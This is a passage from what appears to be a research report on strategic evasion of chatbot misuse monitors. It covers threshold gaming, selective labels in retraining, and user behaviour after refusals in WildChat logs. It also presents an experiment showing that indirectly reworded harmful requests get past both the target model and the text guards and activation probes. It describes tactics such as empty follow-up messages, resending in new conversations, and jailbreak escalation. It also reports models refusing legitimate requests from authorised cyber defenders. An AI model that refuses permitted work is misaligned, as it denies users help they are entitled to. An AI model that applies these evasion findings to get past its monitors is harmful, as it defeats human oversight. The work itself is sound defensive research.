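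**share of harmful requests flagged = 1 − threshold − m**

or zero if that is negative. The share falls from 40% to 10%, although everyone still wants exactly what they wanted before.

A company that knew *m* could adjust its threshold as the admissions jury did. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 would bring the share of harmful requests flagged back to 40%. But most people who send harmless requests have no reason to reword them in advance, so the lower threshold would flag more of their requests by mistake. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that 1% of the harmless ones score above 0.6 and 5% score above 0.3. The lower threshold then raises the number of harmful requests flagged from 100 to 400, and the number of false alarms from 990 to 4,950.

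By the measure in the convergence theorem, these users hardly react. If the company raises the threshold by 0.01, the 30% of harmful requests bunched at the threshold move by 0.01, and another 1% that can now just reach it move by about 0.3. This makes ε about 0.6 for harmful requests alone, but about 0.006 for all traffic, because the other 99% of requests don't move. Yet the users' evasion has removed three quarters of the true flags. The theorem's ε measures how far the traffic as a whole moves, while a monitor's recall depends on how many harmful requests cross the threshold.

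A small ε doesn't guarantee convergence here either, because the theorem assumes a smooth loss and a hard threshold makes the loss jump. If the company could see which requests were harmful, it would notice the cluster at 0.6 and lower the threshold slightly to catch it. Users would adjust their requests to score just under the new threshold, and the company would lower it again. Eventually there might be so many false alarms that the company would do better to raise the threshold sharply, and the cycle would start over.

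### When users have to discover the rule

The discussion so far has assumed that users know the threshold. Companies rarely publish their thresholds, but Hardt and colleagues warned in 2015 that secrecy is not a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions.

Suppose users of the one-threshold monitor learn by trial, lowering the explicitness of their request by 0.1 after each block and giving up once they have lowered it by 0.3. A thousand people who each want one harmful answer would send 1,900 requests during the search and trigger 1,000 flags, so the flagged share of harmful requests would rise from 40% to 53%. Once they knew the threshold, the share would drop to 10%. Keeping the threshold secret only delays this drop, and the share rises temporarily first, as in the earlier example of 100 people searching for a wording.

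Small mistakes about a hidden rule can have large effects. If users believed the threshold was 0.62, they would disagree with the monitor about only 2% of the original harmful requests. But everyone scoring between 0.62 and 0.92 would reword their requests to score 0.62 and get caught, so the monitor would flag 40% again. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) analysed this effect for lenders that keep their rule secret. They defined the "price of opacity" as the extra error a lender suffers because applicants respond to a guess about the rule. This extra error can be large, because creditworthy applicants aim for the wrong target and the lender turns them down. It can also be negative, as it is here, because the company wants to stop the people who misjudge the rule. However, a chatbot user who gets blocked at 0.62 can try 0.6 a minute later.

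Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, came to an even less favourable conclusion about secrecy. In their model, people cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it, secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by about ten. In other cases the multiplier is the number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same input, which could be enormous for ordinary language. However, unlike a company monitoring misuse, the decision-maker in the model learns after every decision whether it was right.

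A company can also reveal part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives a model in which truthful but incomplete information raises accuracy, because it helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. A chatbot company might try this by telling people how to ask a legitimate biology question without triggering a block. This would work only if the advice were less useful to people with harmful aims.

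Users may also react to a different rule from the one the company measures with. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues analysed institutions that show people one model and use another, and proved that an institution can achieve a lower loss this way than with a single model. They treat this as deception and argue for regulation. A monitor that silently records traffic behind a visible safeguard has the same structure, but doesn't necessarily involve a lie. Rewording that gets past the safeguard may also get past the monitor.

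### What randomness does

People game a classifier because a small change in features can turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance. Braverman and Garg showed that a classifier can remove this incentive by making the probability of acceptance rise gradually. In the one-threshold model, lowering explicitness by 0.3 is worth the effort only if it turns a certain block into a certain pass. Suppose the company instead makes the chance of a block rise steadily from zero at an explicitness of 0.45 to 100% at 0.75. Lowering explicitness by 0.1 then reduces the chance of a block by at most about 33 percentage points, a benefit no greater than the effort, so no users reword their requests. The monitor still blocks 40% of harmful requests.

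Geary and Gouk (2025) proved in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a randomised rule with one option. It can be strictly better. In one constructed example, people whom the classifier should reject sit between two groups that it should accept. All of them can game a single cutoff, and the best fixed rule has an error of 61%. A coin toss between two cutoffs forces each of them to choose which one to game, and the error falls to 50%. Geary and Gouk also found that hiding a fixed rule can work better than randomising while people act alone, but this advantage disappears once people pool a few observations, whereas randomisation still helps even if everybody knows the odds.

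These results depend on each person being judged once. A chatbot user can send the same request repeatedly, and if the company makes a new random draw each time, the user can get it through without rewording it. On the ramp, a request with an explicitness of 0.7 has a five in six chance of being blocked, but a user who sends it ten times has an 84% chance of getting it through at least once. The company could instead make one draw per account and keep it, but then each user would face a fixed threshold and could find it by trial and error.

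Randomised rules are also hard to keep in place. Once nobody is gaming the ramp, the company's data contain honest scores, and a sharp threshold is more accurate on those data. If the company switches to a sharp threshold, the gaming resumes. Braverman and Garg proved that every randomised rule that beats all the fixed ones creates this incentive to switch. In performative prediction terms, such a rule may be optimal but cannot be stable, so a company that retrains routinely will abandon it.

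### Harm that nobody labels

Nearly all of this theory assumes that, after deploying a model, the developer sees both the new data and the correct label for each case. A company that monitors misuse sees all the requests, but it usually learns whether a request was harmful only after flagging and reviewing it.

Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and lenders have it too, because they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) brought it into the theory of performative prediction and proved that retraining only on accepted applicants can lead to a model as far from the right one as the range of permitted models allows, even if applicants don't react to the model. In the proof, the lender accepts a tenth of applicants. Retraining on that tenth moves the model to one end of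 its range, while complete data would have moved it to the other.

A lender learns which loans were bad when borrowers default, but it doesn't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. Monitoring misuse is harder in one respect, because the errors that stay hidden are the harmful requests the monitor let through, which the company most needs to count.

This can go badly wrong in the one-threshold model. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that 1% of harmless requests score above 0.6 and 0.1% above 0.9. The company reviews every flagged request and retrains on the results.

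| | Threshold | True flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before users react | 0.6 | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| Users react | 0.6 | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Company retrains on reviewed flags | 0.9 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| Users react again | 0.9 | 0 | 99 | 0% |

After the first reaction, every confirmed harmful request scores above 0.9, because everyone who could lower their score to 0.6 has done so. On the reviewed data, raising the threshold to 0.9 would therefore remove nine tenths of the false alarms and lose none of the true flags. But users who could not lower their scores to 0.6 can easily lower them to 0.9, so after the change the monitor stops catching anybody. The company now sees no confirmed misuse, and its reviewed flags will never give it a reason to lower the threshold. This is an echo chamber in the sense of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, but a worse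 one, because the model performs badly even on its own data and the company can't see that.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies performative prediction to chatbot safeguards. In its simulation, a classifier screens requests, attackers incur a penalty for rewording them, and the defender retrains the classifier until it stops changing. The defender is given the true intent behind every request. The formula for the attackers' response also appears to have a sign error, which pushes malicious requests further onto the malicious side of the boundary, where they are easier to catch. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that retraining would stabilize the classifier against people who are actually evading it.

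Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy for missing labels. For each rejected applicant, the lender estimates the highest and lowest plausible probability of repayment from similar applicants it accepted, then trains its model against the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants a round, the ranges narrowed to a width of about 0.08 over 400 rounds. The resulting model had nearly the same loss as one trained with every label and came closer to the stable model than the other methods they tried.

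To use the method, a lender must know how quickly the probability of repayment can change from one applicant to a similar one, and a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone. The main experiments also assume that applicants with the same features stay equally likely to repay, whatever model is in use. Evasion breaks the equivalent assumption in monitoring, because when users react to the threshold of 0.6, 300 harmful requests arrive at a score where there were previously very few, and a request with that score becomes more likely to be harmful. Valdrighi and colleagues extend the method to such cases, but the lender must then also know how quickly the probability of repayment can change for applicants with the same features.

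In another experiment, they estimated the first of these quantities from a small group of applicants accepted at random. This is expensive for a lender because some of those loans will go bad. A company that monitors misuse can get the equivalent labels by reviewing a random sample of requests that no monitor flagged, without letting any extra requests through. In the example, a random tenth of all traffic would contain about 100 harmful requests at every stage in the table, though reviewers would still have to recognise them in their new wording.

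## What users do after a refusal

A user who meets a refusal may be determined, annoyed or only idly curious, and may just close the window. The theory of strategic users assumes instead that people respond to a safeguard in whatever way serves them best. Most of what researchers know about how people react to refusals comes from two public collections of chat logs, whose users are atypical.

### Whose conversations the logs hold

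WildChat holds about 4.8 million conversations from a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models and in return let researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a demonstration site where visitors could choose from a list of models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users asked for much the same things as Copilot's heaviest users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) suggests that WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted anonymity for disallowed prompts.

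WildChat users probably push back harder after a refusal than most people, so retry rates from WildChat are more likely to be too high than too low for an ordinary chatbot. The logs date from 2023 to mid-2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models in them. The main analyses of refusals cover only English conversations. An effect found in these logs may well run in the same direction in the chatbots of late 2026, but its size may differ.

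Refusals are rare, making up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They are concentrated among sensitive requests. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, among WildChat prompts that ask for a story, models refused about 23% of explicit ones (those with sexual, fetish or crude bodily content) and 1.9% of the rest.

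### The same prompt, refused and answered

Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer overstates the effect of a refusal, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model replies. Users of Koala-13b, an open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

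Kireyev made that allowance by using the randomness in models' answers as a natural experiment. In one case, the log for a version of GPT-4 Turbo contained the same request for a cartoon episode ten times. The model refused nine times and complied once, and nothing about the prompt explains the difference. Exact duplicates are too rare to support the whole analysis, so Kireyev also fitted statistical models that use a prompt's content and risk score to predict how likely the AI model was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue. Users counted as continuing if they sent another message in the same conversation after the model's first reply. The analysis excludes prompts that OpenAI's moderation classifier gave a negligible risk score.

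The logs covered 15 models. Some appeared in more than one body of traffic, making 19 combinations of model and traffic, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table below, "general" means a sample of ordinary WildChat traffic, and "enriched" means a sample that Kireyev stocked with risky prompts.

| Model | Traffic | Change in share of users who continue (points) | 95% interval |
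|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, enriched | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, enriched | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, enriched | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, enriched | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
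| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, enriched | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, enriched | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, enriched | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven of the 13 estimates show a clear drop in the share of conversations that continue after a refusal, from 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six are statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the largest estimate, about 17 of every 100 conversations in which GPT-4 refused the first request ended there but would otherwise have continued.

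These estimates are valid only if nothing besides the prompt's content and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next move. For six of the 13 estimates, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. A weaker one could overturn the other seven. The method also fails for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that it answered too few similar prompts to allow a comparison.

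The style of a refusal also seems to matter. On the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6. In a controlled experiment, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that participants rated direct refusals most negatively and partial compliance least negatively. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 head-to-head votes between chatbots and found that refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, against 36% for normal answers. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was plainly sensitive. These votes don't measure whether users left, but if style affects which users continue, a company could change its later refusal counts just by rewriting its refusal message.

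### What the people who stay are doing

Continuing after a refusal seldom means that the user is satisfied. Kireyev had an AI model sort the follow-up messages, and 58% of those containing text repeated or rephrased the refused request. Another 20% escalated with threats, manipulation or a jailbreak (wording meant to make a model disregard its restrictions), while 10% moved to a new topic and 8% complained.

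Users can also pressure a model with friendly messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined WildChat prompts that had led to praise from the user and found that many were jailbreak attempts in which the user was encouraging the model to go further. A company that treats praise as evidence of good answers would count some of its worst answers as good.

GPT-3.5-turbo is the exception in the table because its estimate is positive. Its users retried or escalated in 78% of non-empty follow-ups, the same share as across all 13 estimates together, so this can't explain the difference. However, 41% of their follow-ups were empty, compared with at most 5.5% for any other estimate. Sending an empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check it frequently produced what it had just refused.

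Kireyev also paired each refusal with an answer to a very similar prompt, and with this second method estimated the increase for GPT-3.5-turbo at 7.0 points. When the pairs had to come from different people, the increase fell to 1.9 points, so the extra activity seems to come from a group of persistent users who kept resubmitting their own prompts. The interval in the table is wide enough that there may have been no real increase. The empty messages are still a warning for anyone who monitors requests, because an input classifier that reads only the newest message has nothing to flag.

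### Casual users leave and persistent ones remain

If refusals deter casual users but not persistent ones, the remaining traffic becomes harder to monitor even if nobody learns to evade safeguards. Suppose 900 casual users ask plainly and 100 persistent users reword their requests, each sending one harmful request a week. At the rates from the earlier weekly example (90% of plain requests flagged and 5% answered, 20% of reworded ones flagged and 50% answered), this produces 830 true flags and 95 harmful answers a week.

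If 500 of the casual users give up permanently, true flags fall by 54% but harmful answers fall by 26%, and recall falls from 83% to 76%. Unlike learning, departures alone can't make harmful answers rise, but here they make the improvement look about twice as large as it is.

It is unclear whether refusals sort people this way. At first sight, the two estimates for GPT-4o suggest that they do. The estimated drop after a refusal was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in the enriched sample, with the same version of the model, on the same site, in overlapping months. This difference would make sense if people who send risky prompts are harder to discourage.

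But the two intervals overlap, and the labels "general" and "enriched" are misleading. Both estimates exclude prompts with negligible risk scores, and among the remaining prompts, the median score was higher in the general traffic (0.18) than in the enriched sample (0.14). GPT-4o-mini also shows the opposite pattern, a smaller loss in general traffic, though neither of its estimates differs clearly from zero. It is sensible to infer from the GPT-3.5-turbo case and common experience that refusals sort casual users from persistent ones, but Kireyev's data don't establish this.

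There is better evidence that changes in who is asking can outweigh changes in how each person asks. Hicke and Tomlinson found that over six months of 2024, the habits of Copilot's users as a whole shifted about three times as much as those of individuals, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. They studied habits such as message length and type of task, but not refusals.

In the enriched WildChat sample, the refusal rate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo tripled, from 8.4% that month to 25.4% in March 2024, although the version stayed fixed. Adding the date barely improved Kireyev's predictions of which prompts the model would refuse, which suggests that the prompts had changed, though the reason is unknown.

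Some users who leave go to a competitor. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with six people who had used chatbots for mental health support, one of whom had switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. Another preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject, because the refusal made it clear that something she had said was "tripping the system". Neither was trying to do harm. Six interviews can't show how common either reaction is, but the second illustrates that a clear refusal also tells people which requests to reword.

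### Trying again in a new conversation

Kireyev's measure counts anyone who sends no further message in a conversation as having disengaged. Some of those people may have opened a new conversation and asked again. In the GPT-3.5-turbo log, the same jailbreak text came from the same internet address in two conversations within a month. The conversation ended immediately when the model refused and continued when it answered.

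To find retries like this, Deshmukh and colleagues linked WildChat prompts by their wording, even across conversations. They collected 275,635 prompts that asked for a story and grouped those that shared at least half of their three-word sequences. They then arranged each group into an "edit tree", in which every prompt after the first is attached to the earlier prompt it most resembles. This produced 24,291 trees with at least two prompts.

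In 94.2% of cases, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation. That share is high partly because the method ignores short follow-ups within a conversation, such as a request to change one character. Even so, a researcher who looked for these revisions only within conversations would miss nearly all of them.

Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that came after a refusal repeated the previous text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that came after an answer. The 8% is a baseline, because people also resend a prompt to get another version of a story they liked. A refusal therefore roughly doubles resending. Neither figure counts reworded prompts as repeats.

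For the average user, about 36% of the resends were not refused. Among people who had resent prompts in both new and old conversations, a resend succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the old one. A likely reason is that the old conversation includes the model's refusal, which is part of the input for its next reply.

Counts by conversation are less reliable than they seem. Someone who gets a refusal, opens a new conversation and gets the answer leaves one conversation that ends in a refusal and another that contains none. An analyst would probably count one success for the safeguard and one ordinary chat. To connect the two, a company has to match conversations by account or by wording. WildChat identifies people only by hashed IP addresses, so one person on two networks looks like two people. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore merged addresses whose prompts were nearly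 identical, at the risk of merging strangers who had copied the same text.

### Jailbreaks that come first

Deshmukh and colleagues concluded that jailbreaking is typically an up-front strategy and not a reaction to refusal. In 83.1% of the edit trees that contained a jailbreak, the opening prompt was already one. If users mainly turned to jailbreaks after being refused, most of these trees would have opened with a plain request.

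Part of this figure may come from how the trees were built. Suppose a person sends a plain prompt of 100 words, gets a refusal, and tries again with 150 words of jailbreak text in front. The two prompts share only 98 of 248 three-word sequences, or 40%, which is below the threshold of one half. Unless some intermediate version connects them, the second prompt starts a new tree and counts as an opening jailbreak, even though it was a reaction to a refusal. It is unclear how often this happened, but the median story prompt was only 114 words long, so an added passage would not have to be very long to split a tree.

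Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, many people evidently begin with a jailbreak. Some people who want explicit stories may use one routinely, for reasons that have little to do with refusals. In that case, refusing less often would not reduce evasion much. Or these people may have learned from refusals in earlier sessions or on other services, and now start with wording they expect to work. Tighter safeguards would then lead, after a delay, to more prompts that open with a jailbreak.

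Research on habits makes earlier learning plausible. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes WildChat users' phrasing as "sticky" and shaped by their early, more random attempts. If so, somebody who finds a working jailbreak in their first few sessions may well keep using it. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's most active users already behaved differently from others near the start, which is consistent with users bringing their habits with them. But neither study was about evasion.

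Some people turn to jailbreaks when a model refuses. In Kireyev's logs, jailbreaks and other escalation made up 20% of follow-ups after a refusal and 6.5% after an answer. This comparison does not adjust for what people had asked, so part of the gap may reflect who gets refusals.

There is also evidence against a steady escalation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. As newer models got better at resisting jailbreaks, toxic output fell while users' attempts remained stable. This is weaker evidence about harmful answers in general than about toxic language, because a politely written guide to fraud doesn't count as toxic.

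The two explanations overlap because many jailbreaks are texts that people copy from each other. Someone who pastes one in may never have been refused, although the person who wrote it probably had been. Users as a group can therefore be reacting to safeguards even when an individual user is not. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to follow people from their first visit and know what they had seen on other services, which WildChat's data does not allow.

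If most jailbreaks come in the opening prompt, a company that measures evasion by searching its logs for refusals followed by rewording will miss most of it. The search will also flag many users who were doing nothing wrong.

### Rewording by people with harmless requests

Honest users have good reason to rephrase a request that a model has mistakenly refused. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from authorised defenders, but the three models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 12.2% of them overall.

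The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused most often where defenders most needed help, including 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure. Vocabulary explains only part of the difference, since prompts about malware or intrusions differ from others in more than wording. Attack terms and statements of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well.

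The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the students said their work was authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending "blue team", against 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust these claims because attackers make them too. When the researchers had a language model remove the claims and keep the technical request, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time.

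The absolute rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 200 responses, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle such requests better.

People also reword requests that were refused for reasons unrelated to safety. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the chat histories of 36 undergraduates, who mostly ran into the limits of what the system could do. One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question and was told that an AI has no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. When ChatGPT said it couldn't see the pictures in question, another student replied with an insult and left.

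Long, persistent revision is also not a reliable sign of evasion. Deshmukh and colleagues found that edit trees with explicit content were 1.78 times as large as the same users' other trees. Most of that difference remained among trees without any refusals, where the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. These users were revising their stories at length because they were interested in them.

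Harmless rewording could outnumber the harmful kind. Suppose a model refuses 800 of 1,000 harmful requests and, by mistake, 990 of 99,000 harmless ones. If users reword half of the refused requests in each group and get an answer, the log will contain 400 evasions and 495 corrections of mistaken refusals. A company that reported all 895 as evasion would more than double the true number. If it trained a classifier to flag the pattern, most of the users it flagged would have made harmless requests.

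When honest users reword their requests, they can also make harmless traffic harder to recognise. A student who learns to leave out the words "blue team" gets more help from the model, but removes the detail that would have helped a human reviewer see that the request was legitimate.

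## Why reworded requests pass the model and the monitor together

Karne measured how rewording affects the model and the monitor on the same requests, and found that rewordings that get past one tend to get past the other. If the two effects were independent, the monitor would still catch many of the requests that got past the model. The experiment involved no real users, so it can't show how often people reword, but it did measure the flag rate and answer rate for each kind of wording, which are needed for the earlier formula for plain and reworded requests.

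### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and wrote up each one at three levels of explicitness. The blunt version states the aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version leaves it implied. One version was always the benchmark's own wording, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Two AI judges then checked that the versions asked for the same thing in the same detail.

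That check matters because an indirect request for something milder might deserve an answer. Two people reviewed 100 of the sets. One judged the underlying request unchanged in 97% of them, and the other in all of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, respectively, but often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the blunt and indirect versions are therefore more reliable than comparisons involving the direct version.

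Biology is underrepresented. Karne began with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that Claude refused to rewrite, most of them about biology.

The target model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, whose weights are public. It received every version eight times, and an AI judge labelled the responses. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied, so "answered" means that a person could get a compliant response within eight attempts.

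Seven monitors scored the same requests. Four were text guards, language models trained or instructed to classify text as safe or unsafe. Two were activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers Gemma computes internally while processing a request. The last, Latent Guard, compares those numbers with Gemma's averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, then kept it fixed for all three wordings.

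### More answers and fewer flags

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request. Human annotators read a sample of 200 answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

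The monitors' flag rates fell as the model answered more requests. The last column of the table shows how many of the 344 newly answered requests each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, direct | Flagged, indirect | Recall on indirect requests Gemma refused | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
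| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 79% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 94% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 72% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Depending on the monitor, between 44% and 93% of the newly answered requests went unflagged.

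Recall on answered requests measures protection better than ordinary recall, which also includes requests the model refused. Flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harmful answer. Among indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught the refused ones 6.4 times as often as the answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the ratio was 1.1 for indirect requests and 2.0 for direct ones.

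Monitors may have flagged the answered requests less often because those requests were milder. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four text guards pooled, recall was 1.13 to 1.88 times higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category. Severity could still vary within a category. The fall in flag rates from blunt to indirect wording avoids this problem because it compares versions of the same request.

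The result also held for a second target model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests and 27 of the blunt ones. The best text guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that became answerable when worded more softly. All the requests were single messages in English, so the rates may differ for long conversations and other languages.

### The same arithmetic with measured rates

If 1,000 people each sent a blunt harmful request, then at the rates Karne measured, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 940 of the requests and Gemma would answer about 19. If half the people switched to indirect wording, flags would fall 42%, to about 545, and answered requests would rise about fourteenfold, to about 272.

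If the company blocks everything its monitor flags, only requests that are both answered and unflagged do harm. The measured recall on answered requests gives these numbers for each text guard:

| Monitor | Flags, all blunt | Flags, half indirect | Answered and unflagged, all blunt | Answered and unflagged, half indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 940 | 545 | 9 | 257 |
| Qwen3Guard | 990 | 695 | 5 | 197 |
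| WildGuard | 990 | 765 | 5 | 142 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 760 | 675 | 11 | 124 |

The figures for all-blunt traffic are rough because they rest on the 12 blunt requests that Gemma answered, but the rise in harmful requests that get through is large for every monitor. The best-performing monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, gives the weakest warning of this rise. Its flags fall by only 11%, which could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation, while the harmful requests that get through rise from about 11 to about 124.

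These counts assume that each person tries up to eight times. Fewer would succeed on a single attempt, but the number of answers would still rise. In the least favourable case, where Gemma would answer the 12 blunt requests every time and each of the 340 indirect ones only once in eight, the number of answers to 1,000 single attempts would rise from 19 to about 42, before any blocking.

### How a good summary score hid the gap

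Developers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, yet it missed 53% of those that Gemma answered. Of the other six monitors, five scored between 0.83 and 0.92, and only Llama Guard 3, at 0.70, looked clearly weak.

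AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a company has to pick one that produces few false alarms. Suppose a monitor scores half of all harmful requests above every harmless one, and the other half above exactly 90% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests catches only the first half. To catch the rest, the company would have to flag 10% of harmless requests. AUROC also gives equal weight to every harmful request, including those the model would refuse.

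When Karne loosened the thresholds to allow a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 newly answered requests, down from 177, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. At that rate, a service with 99,000 harmless requests would get 9,900 false alarms.

A monitor's recall "at a 1% false positive rate" also applies only to traffic like the harmless prompts used to set its threshold. The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts, even the best monitor missed 258 of the 344.

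### Explicitness read as harm

According to Karne, the model and the monitors both treat explicit wording as evidence of harm, so softening a request's wording weakens that evidence for both, even though the aim is the same.

The first evidence comes from activations, the internal numbers that the probes read. Karne took Gemma's average activations for known harmful prompts, subtracted the averages for harmless ones, and used the difference as a scale of apparent harm. One unit on the scale is the standard deviation among ordinary harmless prompts. For the 344 newly answered requests, the softer versions that Gemma answered scored an average of 3.8 units lower than the blunt versions. On a similar scale inside Qwen3Guard, they scored 2.1 units lower. The softer wording therefore weakened the signal available to the probes, which helps to explain why they did no better than the text guards.

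The second piece of evidence is a steering experiment, in which a researcher changes a model's activations directly without changing the text. Karne used half of the requests to estimate the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect version of a request to the blunt one. Karne then added that shift to Qwen3Guard's activations for the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. Without steering, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests.

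| What Karne added to the activations | Flagged after half the average shift | Flagged after the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| The shift from indirect to blunt | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the "harm" component removed | 57% | 85% |
| A shift measured on harmless requests only | 70% | 96% |
| A random change of the same size | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most informative because the difference between blunt and indirect *harmless* requests contains no harmful aim, yet adding it made the guard flag nearly everything.

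The experiment shows that bluntness in the activations can change this guard's verdict, but it doesn't prove that bluntness explains most misses in ordinary use. Karne steered only one guard, and information about harm may remain elsewhere in the activations after one "harm" component is removed. The indirect versions also combine several kinds of indirectness, so the data don't show which kind matters most. The indirect versions were the longest, but length is an unlikely explanation because the direct versions were the shortest and their flag rates fell between the other two.

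In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether guard models change their verdict when text is paraphrased without changing its meaning. Paraphrasing flipped 50% of verdicts on prompts that the larger version of Llama Guard 3 had confidently classified as unsafe, but only 0.25% on those it had confidently classified as safe. If rewording often removes the unsafe label from harmful requests and rarely adds it to harmless ones, even aimless rewording will tend to lower the number of flags.

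Surface features can also cause false alarms. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to reject prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to divert a model from its task. Inserting a single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, one defence raised the rejection rate for the second question from 4% to 90%, apparently because attacks in its training data usually came late in the prompt.

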